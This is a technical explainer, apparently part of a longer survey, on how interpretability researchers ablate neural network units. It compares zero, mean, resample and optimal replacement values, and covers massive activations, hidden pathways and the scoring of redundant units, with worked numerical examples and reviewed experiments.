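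For text, researchers can use one mean for all positions or a separate mean for each. Li and Janson calculated separate means from 20,000 samples, but their prompts differed in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation and would identify the prompt. They avoided this by pooling the later positions. The same choice applies to channels in an image network. A single mean for the whole grid removes all spatial structure, but a separate mean for each cell keeps the typical layout, such as higher values near the top for a channel that responds to sky.

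### When the next layer isn't linear

In the kitchen example, resample ablation doubles the effects found by mean ablation, to 4 for A and 24 for B, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. The ranking stays the same here, but the two methods can disagree in other cases. One commenter on the blog post described mean ablation as an approximation to averaging the results over all possible replacements that takes little compute. The approximation is good if the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, and it can be poor otherwise.

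Suppose B instead feeds a neuron that passes on any value up to 1 but can't go higher. With B at 0, 0, 0 and 4, this neuron outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. Measured by the mean squared change in the neuron's output, four ways of ablating B give these results:

| Replacement for B | Neuron's output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant, 0.25 | 0.25 on every input | 0.1875 |
| Zero | 0 on every input | 0.25 |
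| Random draw from B's values | 0 three times in four, otherwise 1 | 0.375 |
| Mean, 1 | 1 on every input | 0.75 |

Mean ablation now does three times as much damage as zeroing. It sets B's activation to 1, a value B never has on these inputs, and this switches the next neuron fully on every time.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation harmed the performance of trained image networks more than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. In the linear example, mean ablation can never do more damage than zeroing, which suggests that nonlinear layers caused the extra harm. Many ReLU units output zero on most inputs, and fixing such a unit at its mean gives it a small positive output on every input.

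### Units whose silence matters

Zeroing a unit has no effect on an input where its activation is already zero, even if the network relies on that zero. If B detects microwaves, its activation of zero on the first three photographs is evidence that they don't contain one. Zeroing B doesn't change the output for these photographs, so the whole measured effect comes from the fourth.

This can distort a ranking. Suppose the linear network has another unit, M, also with a weight of 2 and with activations of 4, 4, 4 and 0. M carries the same information as B, because both units distinguish the fourth photograph from the others. Mean ablation gives each unit an effect of 12, whereas zeroing gives 16 for B and 48 for M.

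M's larger score comes from the wrong photographs, because M's activation is unusual only on the fourth and zeroing M has no effect there. Mean ablation sets M to 3 and changes the four outputs by −2, −2, −2 and +6, so three quarters of the total squared change comes from the fourth photograph. Zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing, so a researcher who zeroes units and measures accuracy on one class will miss every unit that helps by being inactive on that class.

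### The smallest possible effect

One way to choose a replacement value is to consider which part of the damage comes from losing the unit. Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the input that the unit carried, from *spoofing*, the harm caused by false information in the replacement value. The false information may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other units and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and avoid spoofing.

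Suppose a network relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and normally gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information were removed and the network responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured as the divergence from the original prediction, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the experimenter inserts the component's activation from the other input, the network becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The inserted activation is one the component normally produces, so using realistic values doesn't prevent spoofing, in which the replacement gives the network misleading information.

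Li and Janson define *total ablation* as replacing an activation with a value that is statistically independent of the input. This includes zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, but not counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise, because their replacement values still depend on the input and may carry information about it.

Optimal ablation has the smallest effect on the loss of any total ablation. Let *g*(*c*) be the average loss when the constant *c* replaces the activation. Optimal ablation uses the constant *c*\* that minimizes *g*. Any other total ablation chooses a fixed or random replacement value without regard to the input, so its expected loss is an average of *g*(*c*) over the values it chooses. That average can't be lower than the minimum, *g*(*c*\*).

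B in the linear network is an example, with *g*(0) = 16 and *g*(4) = 48. Resample ablation picks 0 three times in four and 4 otherwise, which gives an average of (3 × 16 + 48) / 4 = 24. The best constant in this network is the mean, 1, where *g* has its lowest value, 12. Li and Janson note that the mean is best whenever the rest of the model is linear in the component's value and the loss is a squared distance. In other cases there is no formula for *c*\*, so they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

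Since neither *c*\* nor any other total ablation provides information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing. They measured this excess in GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that Mary gave something to someone, and it should continue with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons) and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They compared the results with counterfactual ablation, which used copies of the prompts with random names.

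| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |

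For the median component, optimal ablation, which uses a better constant, does almost nine tenths less damage than zeroing and two thirds less than mean ablation. Zeroing also produces the component ranking least similar to the one from counterfactual ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation have similar effects for the median component, but the mean effect of optimal ablation is only about an eighth that of counterfactual ablation, so the two methods must differ greatly on some components with large effects.

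The gap between zero and optimal ablation may be smaller for single neurons than for these much larger components, because a neuron has only one number to adjust at each position in the text. The optimal constant for an attention head is a list of numbers at each position, which leaves a lot of room to improve on zero ablation.

Li and Janson also tested optimal ablation on circuits. They searched for the connections between GPT-2 small's components that best reproduced the full model when the rest were ablated. With 1,000 of the 32,491 connections kept, the loss was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

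Li and Janson then looked at a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the name task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson see this as support for optimal ablation, because the earlier researchers understood the mechanism in detail and had probably included the parts that matter. This reasoning depends on the handmade circuit being nearly right, which Miller and colleagues' tests put in some doubt.

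Li and Janson also studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject of the sentence, using either noise or a fitted constant, and then restored parts of the model to see which ones recovered the answer. The fitted constant concentrated the effect in fewer places. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. Layers in the middle of the model that seemed to matter slightly with noise, recovering 7.0% on average, recovered only 1.7% with the constant.

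### Is the least damage the right measure?

The proof shows that optimal ablation gives the smallest effect, but whether that effect is the correct one depends on accepting Li and Janson's definition of importance, which compares the full model with the best performance it could have achieved without the component. The agreement with counterfactual ablation is separate but limited evidence, because counterfactual ablation is only a partial ablation and was tested here on a single task.

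The definition treats a unit as important only if its response to the input matters. Unit A scores only 2 because a constant can replace it with little harm, even though the output would be about 10 lower without the unit. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what information a unit provides, or for an engineer who can add the missing constant to a bias in the next layer. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know everything the unit contributes, because the score leaves out the part that the fitted constant replaces.

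Li and Janson acknowledge two limitations. Some spoofing can remain, because if a component always gives strong and exact information about the input, every replacement value may mislead the rest of the model. The fitted constants could also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many unused mechanisms would be wasteful. But McGrath and colleagues found later layers of a language model compensating for ablated ones, so spare capacity is common enough to take into account.

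Fitting a separate constant to each task makes a unit's effects harder to compare across tasks. The constant preserves whatever the unit does on all of a task's inputs, so the measured effect excludes that contribution. Because each task has a different constant, the effects have different baselines, and a larger effect on one task doesn't necessarily mean that the unit contributes more to it. A small reference set also makes the effect look too small if the same inputs are used to fit the constant and measure the effect. With only one input, the constant equals the unit's own activation and every unit scores zero. Researchers should therefore fit the constant on some inputs and measure the effect on others.

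The search also takes computing time. Trying 20 constants for each of 512 units requires 10,240 passes through the data, compared with 512 for zeroing, although gradient descent can reduce the number. Constants for sets of units are harder to find, because the best constant for one unit depends on which others are ablated. Li and Janson considered it infeasible to refit the constants for every candidate circuit, which ruled out two existing search methods.

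### The case for zero

Zeroing needs no reference set, edited copies or fitting, and it uses the same baseline for every task. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls it a clear test of necessity because it completely eliminates a head's contribution. A commenter on the blog post argued that someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros, since any other replacement provides part of the behaviour. In the name task, for example, a mean over the task's prompts already contains the signal that the next word should be a name, which a circuit would have to produce itself if zeros were used.

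*Thinking Sparks!* makes the most detailed case for zeroing. It examines attention heads that emerge when developers train language models to reason, and measures how scores on standard benchmarks change when those heads are removed. The paper acknowledges that mean or counterfactual ablation is often better for reconstructing a small circuit on tightly controlled prompts, but it aims to test whether performance depends on the heads' full contribution, including the constant part. In preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads. Mean ablation may have been too mild, or the groups may have differed mainly in their constant output, and the comparison alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

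A network's training can also make zero a natural choice. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson agree that zeroing measures deletion accurately in such a network, but add that dropout tends to spread each computation over many units, which makes the computation harder to locate. Retraining an existing network with dropout doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a different network.

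The main objection to zero is that it can itself be a misleading signal. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, warn that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and so strongly affect whatever receives it. They consider the mean a better substitute for missing information because it is the most general estimate of the withheld value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for reducing a model to the parts needed for one task. Maintaining good performance required keeping more components than with mean ablation.

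A strong effect can be useful if the aim is to disable something. Li and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for connections whose removal would reduce toxic text. Ablating 12 of the 11,611 connections with zeros lowered the average toxicity of the model's responses to toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used means instead, the search ablated 84 connections and toxicity fell to 0.280. The two searches used slightly different settings, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the replacement value alone.

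Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree closely. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school-level mathematics problems. Accuracy on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and accuracy on arithmetic fell by 60.2% and 55.4% respectively. These differences are within the variation between samples, and general performance fell by 1.0% with both methods. But the five heads came from a study that used zeroing throughout, so the agreement doesn't show that mean ablation would have selected the same heads. For one head in another model, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that zeroing cut the activity of an internal feature by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%.

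## How zeroing pushes a network outside its normal activations

Zeroing a unit removes its information, but it can also leave later layers with activations that the network never produces on ordinary inputs, which researchers call *out of distribution*. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* separates the damage from these two effects. It assumes, as a working model, that losing the information does the same damage whichever constant replaces the activation, and that the rest of the damage grows as the constant moves away from the unit's usual value. Under this assumption, zeroing mostly measures lost information for units that are normally near zero, and the measurement includes more of the disturbance the further a unit's usual value is from zero.

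### A missing constant

Suppose unit U outputs 10 on every image, while unit V outputs between 0 and 4 depending on the image. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(U + V − 10), which normally equals V. Zeroing U changes this to ReLU(V − 10), which is 0 for every image. The network therefore loses everything V contributed, even though the experimenter didn't change V, and the measured effect of ablating U includes this whole loss. Setting U to its mean of 10 would change nothing, because U already outputs 10 on every image.

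In the previous section's kitchen example, a missing constant shifted the output by a fixed amount. Here, the missing constant pushes a neuron below its threshold, so the neuron no longer passes on another unit's signal.

This matters more often when activations are further from zero on average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* ablated the 1% of units most closely tied to syntax, replacing their activations once with zeros and once with their means over grammatical sentences. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.988 to 0.999, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line. Mean activations in these models are around 0.0001 or less, so the two methods replace activations with almost the same value. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, where many means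 differ significantly from zero. We would expect this pattern if nonzero means made the two methods' results differ, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studied *latents*, which are features that a small auxiliary network extracts from a layer's activations. It split the estimated effect of zeroing a latent into a term from the latent's mean activation and a covariance term. The covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, 34% and 39% for two Gemma-2 models, and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the mean term was usually larger in three of the four models. The GPT-2 and Llama figures come from only 46 and 23 estimates, respectively.

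### Normalisation rescales what remains

Many transformers normalise together all the numbers that a layer reads. A simple version treats the numbers as a vector and divides each one by the vector's length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the experimenter zeroes the second entry, the vector is (3, 0), which has length 3 and becomes (1, 0). The first entry rises from 0.6 to 1 after normalisation, even though its unit still outputs 3.

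In general, if the vector has length *L* and the experimenter zeroes an entry of size *a*, the layer reads every other entry as if it had grown by this factor:

growth of the remaining entries = *L* / √(*L*² − *a*²)

Zeroing the 4 in (3, 4) rescales the 3 by a factor of 5/3. For one of 4,096 entries of equal size, the factor is 1.00012, which is too small to matter to later layers. Rescaling becomes a problem when one entry makes up much of the vector's length, or when the experimenter zeroes many entries together. Zeroing half of 4,096 equal entries makes the other half 41% larger. Replacing an entry with its mean avoids most of this rescaling if the entry doesn't vary much, because the length hardly changes.

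Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect in a finished network, because its stored statistics are separate for each channel.

### Massive activations in language models

The clearest evidence that zeroing an activation can do harm unrelated to the information it carries comes from a few extremely large activations in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. They always occurred in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

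These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the next averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size in the same model varied far more relative to its mean, averaging 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero or to their means at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five next tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 71.9% to 37.5%. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing them made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their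 means left perplexity unchanged in both models and moved accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations caused no drop in performance.

Fixing the activations at their means removes all the information they carry about the text, yet the models performed as well as before, so the collapse came entirely from setting the activations to zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which the model stores in tokens that carry little meaning.

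The damage spreads through attention. Each token divides a total attention weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. In the layers after the massive activations appear, most of this weight goes to the few tokens that hold them. The contribution from those tokens is nearly the same for every receiving token, so it acts as a constant.

Normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, is part of the mechanism. Suppose a token's vector contains the two averages above, 2,557 and −1,507, and 4,094 other entries with a size of 0.5. The two large entries account for nearly all of the vector's length, so the rescaled vector is almost the same in every text. If they are zeroed, the other entries become about 93 times larger after rescaling, and the next layer receives a very different vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that attention and MLP blocks in modern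 transformers receive only normalised inputs, so the size of a vector has a limited direct role. The blocks receive the proportions between the entries, and zeroing the two large ones changes these greatly.

The link between massive values and concentrated attention depends on the architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that other normalisation designs suppress the massive values, but attention still concentrates on a few tokens.

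Later tests showed that zeroing massive activations doesn't always cause a collapse. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models, keeping the special marker that normally starts a text. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of these models.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
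|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B belong to the same family, yet zeroing multiplied perplexity by more than 12 in one and raised it by 11% in the other. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguishes the two cases. The damage tended to be worse in models where the massive values appear suddenly in the first layers, stay constant and vanish suddenly near the end, but this pattern is weak and Gemma-7B doesn't fit it. So an unusually large activation is a reason to doubt a zeroing score, but its size doesn't predict how misleading the score is.

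Researchers also disagree about whether training can prevent massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias parameters in the attention layers, and these models did not develop massive activations. Owen and colleagues report that this works for some models but not others.

### Shifts that add up

A shift that is negligible for one unit can dominate the result for a group. Take units that feed the same output with a weight of 1, vary independently with a variance of 1, and have a mean of 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, zeroing one of them causes a mean squared change of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, compared with 1 for mean ablation. When the experimenter zeroes *n* of them, their variations partly cancel, but their means all push the output the same way:

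mean squared change = *n* + (0.1 × *n*)²

For 100 units, this gives 100 + 100 = 200, so half the measured damage comes from the missing constants. For 1,000 units, it gives 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, and the constants account for 91%. Mean ablation would give 100 and 1,000. If some of the means were negative, the shifts would partly cancel too. So even if zero and mean ablation agree on single units, they may disagree on a large set.

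Circuit researchers regularly ablate large sets of components, because they test a small circuit by removing everything else. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, deleting every component outside a known circuit gives disastrous results. Some of that damage may come from useful components that the circuit left out. The paper's method tests each component in the partly reduced model, so each test already includes the shifts from earlier deletions. With mean ablation, it also replaces each deleted component with a constant added to the residual stream, which prevents the shift.

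### When zero is the normal value

In some networks, a unit's mean activation is a less typical value for it than zero. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that mean ablation did more damage than zeroing in convolutional ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tracked accuracy as they ablated more and more channels, replacing each channel either with zeros or with its mean map, which has a separate average for each position in the grid. They had warned that clamping a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically.

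A plausible explanation is that many ReLU units are off on most inputs, so later layers usually receive zero from them and may never receive the mean. Setting a whole layer to its means gives the next layer an average over many photographs, with every channel slightly active at once. This remains a hypothesis, because Morcos and colleagues didn't report how often their units were off. If it is right, the advantage of zero over the mean should be greatest for the units that are off most often, which a researcher could check.

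If the replacement should be a usual value for the unit, the obvious choice is its most frequent one. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* proposed this in 2024 under the name *peak ablation*. The method sorts a unit's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. The experiment covered two language models that predict the next word (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in masked words (RoBERTa Large) and an image classifier (ViT Base). In each model, it ablated neurons inside the attention layers in steps of 10%, using three random selections of neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after half of these neurons were ablated.

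| Replacement value | OPT | Mistral | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Most frequent value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Best form of resampling | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

The peak (most frequent) value did best in the three language models, but only slightly. In OPT, its lead over the mean was about as large as the variation between random selections, and in ViT the differences between peak, mean and zero were within that variation. But with 90% of the neurons ablated, zero did best in RoBERTa, at 11.2% correct against 6.4% for the peak value. Small differences are unsurprising because most attention neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so their mean and peak values are both close to zero.

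The experiment in which resampling did poorly took its replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, model-generated text or, for ViT, random pixels. Most of these inputs are themselves abnormal, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary inputs.

Some neurons in RoBERTa have activation distributions with two peaks, neither at zero. If a neuron outputs −2 or +2 about equally often, replacing its activation with the mean sets it near 0, a value it never outputs. The most frequent value is one the neuron normally outputs, but later layers then receive the value for one group of inputs even when the input belongs to the other. Li and Janson call this spoofing.

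### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A replacement activation can be normal for its unit and still put the layer in a state that never occurs, because units vary together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius *r*. One input produces activations at (*r*, 0) from the centre, and another produces activations at (0, *r*). Replacing the first unit's activation on the second input with its activation on the first input gives (*r*, *r*). Each coordinate is normal, but the point lies *r*√2 from the centre, 41% further out than any natural state.

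Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input. If the normal activations of two units fill a disc, most of these swaps may stay inside it, but some will land outside. The only exception to this problem is a cloud of activations shaped like a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of normal values is also normal. Fixing a unit at its mean can fail in the same way. If two units are always equal and range from 0 to 10 with a mean of 5, setting one to 5 while the other is at 10 gives a combination the network never produces.

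Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods used on language models move activations away from natural ones, and found a shift with each. None of the three zeroes single units, but the geometric argument applies to any change in one coordinate.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Even if almost every intervention creates unnatural states, those states matter only if they affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, adding *v* to the input *h* has no effect if *Wv* = 0, because then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two units, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 changes nothing downstream, even if the network never produces that pair of values.

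A *pernicious* divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, which is a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to demonstrate this. Four activations, *h*₁ to *h*₄, feed three ReLU neurons:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

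The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The researchers subtracted the average B state from the average A state, which gave (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and added the result to both B states to turn them into A. The last two rows of the table, which are not part of their example, show the effect of zeroing *h*₃.

| State | *h*₁ to *h*₄ | Neurons 1 to 3 | Score |
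|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted towards A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted towards A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| First A input, *h*₃ zeroed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 1 | 1.25 |
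| Second A input, *h*₃ zeroed | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 |

The shift succeeds on both B inputs, since both scores become positive. But the first input's entire score comes from neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the shift imitates how the network recognises A, which is wrong for that input.

Zeroing *h*₃ activates the same hidden neuron, neuron 3. *h*₃ equals 1 on all four natural inputs, so it carries no information about which input is present, but it keeps neuron 3 off. When *h*₃ is zeroed, neuron 3 outputs 1 on both A inputs. Mean ablation would leave *h*₃ at 1 and change nothing.

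A hidden pathway can also affect the answer only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a class C and a context value that favours it. The circuit labels the first shifted B input as A when the context value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the intervention, such a value would be too low to produce C. They call this change *dormant* because tests in the wrong contexts would miss it.

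Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A change that doesn't affect the next layer's overall output may still invalidate a claim about one of that layer's individual weights. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

### Why distance is a doubtful signal

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether measuring how far altered activations lie from natural ones can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the pathway never fired on those prompts and the model's answers stayed the same. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to change a pronoun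 from "he" to "she" or a verb from singular to plural, or the reverse. Finally, they switched off the planted pathways to see which successful interventions depended on them.

Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5. Two common measures of distance at the point of intervention, one to the nearest natural example and one to the local shape of the cloud of natural activations, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

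Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance measures can also raise false alarms. In a small synthetic network, measures set to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the changes that did not affect the output. This can happen because even an extremely unnatural state may not affect the output. Setting a unit with no outgoing weights to a million, for example, would have no effect, while a slight change elsewhere can push a neuron over its threshold.

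Liu and Chen's alternative forces each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations of activations did better in several cases, but not reliably.

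Liu and Chen also applied the range test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was an optimised search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on the verb task depended heavily on such neurons. These figures are reassuring about single neurons but not about combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through combinations. The percentages also may not apply to zeroing, which usually aims to remove an answer, because Liu and Chen studied interventions that aim to produce a particular one.

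### When an abnormal state makes a score wrong

When zero is out of distribution for a unit, the score may reflect more than lost information. Whether that makes the score wrong depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. LLaMA2-13B fails when its massive activations are zeroed, which supports the claim that the model needs them but not the claim that they carry information about the text. The abnormal state isn't a problem for an engineer who plans to delete the unit without compensating for its constant contribution, because deletion produces the same state.

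Zeroing can also agree with other ablations on which component matters most. *Beyond Importance* (2026) scored the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on recalling facts. The first layer's MLP block ranked first whether the ablation used zeros, means or activations from a paired prompt. Lower ranks may still differ, but the result shows that an abnormal replacement need not change which component ranks first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with means to check its results from zeroing.

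An abnormal state can also make a unit look harmful. In the circuit above, only the constant output of *h*₃ keeps neuron 3 inactive. Zeroing *h*₃ raises the scores of both A inputs by 1 and leaves those of both B inputs at 0. If the network turned these scores into probabilities, it would become more confident in the correct answer for A, and its loss would fall. The ablation effect of *h*₃ would be negative, and a researcher might conclude that the network is better off without it.

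## Scoring groups of units when others can take over

The effects of zeroing units one at a time don't generally add up to the effect of zeroing them together, because some units can substitute for each other and others only work in combination. Scores from zeroing single units can't distinguish a useless unit from one that has a backup.

### Redundant units and units that need each other

Suppose two units have activations *a* = *b* = 1, and the output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. The intact output is 1. Zeroing either unit alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change and each unit has an effect of 0. Zeroing both lowers the output to 0, so the pair has an effect of 1, which is the whole output.

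Now let the output be *a* × *b*. Zeroing either unit lowers it from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2 even though the output can only fall by 1, because both scores count the same loss.

| Fall in output | Smaller of 1 and *a* + *b* | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* zeroed | 0 | 1 |
| *b* zeroed | 0 | 1 |
| Both zeroed | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect minus the sum of single effects | +1 | −1 |
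| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it here, we remove the units one by one, credit each with the fall in output when it is removed, and average over all possible orders. In the first network, the unit removed second gets all the credit, and in the second network, the unit removed first does. Each unit is removed first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 in both networks. The Shapley values add up to the total of 1, but the row above them, the *interaction*, is needed to show whether the units replace or require each other.

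A positive interaction can appear even when units aren't redundant. Suppose a classifier gets an image right by a margin of 3, and two unrelated units each contribute 2 to that margin. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1 and a correct answer, but removing both leaves a margin of −1 and a wrong answer. Accuracy shows an interaction even though the units' contributions to the margin add up. Measuring the margin instead avoids this problem.

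In 2019, Meyes and colleagues deleted pairs of units in the first hidden layer of their small digit classifier. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of a 6 after either unit was deleted alone, but failed on them after both were deleted. Deleting a pair could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains. Deleting units 5 and 10 separately raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 and 0.45 percentage points, and deleting both raised it by 5.16. They attribute the larger joint damage to features that two units represent redundantly. Because they measured accuracy, some of that damage could instead come from margins, as in the example above.

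### Removing more and more units

Testing pairs misses redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three units can do a job alone, zeroing one or two of them has no effect. To test larger groups, researchers can zero units one after another, without restoring the earlier ones, and plot accuracy against the number zeroed, which gives a *cumulative ablation curve*.

Morcos and colleagues used these curves in 2018 to compare networks that had memorised their training images with networks that had learned general patterns. They forced some networks to memorise by shuffling a share of the training labels. They then removed units in 10 random orders and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network can't generalise from shuffled labels. Accuracy fell faster in the memorising networks, whether they were trained on digits, small photographs or ImageNet.

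The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The curves reflect both the information lost and the abnormal inputs that later layers receive when many units are zeroed.

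Morcos and colleagues predicted that training with dropout would make a network robust to ablation only up to a point. A network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. They tested this in digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Training accuracy barely fell until the share of ablated units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that rate, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

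### Self-repair in language models

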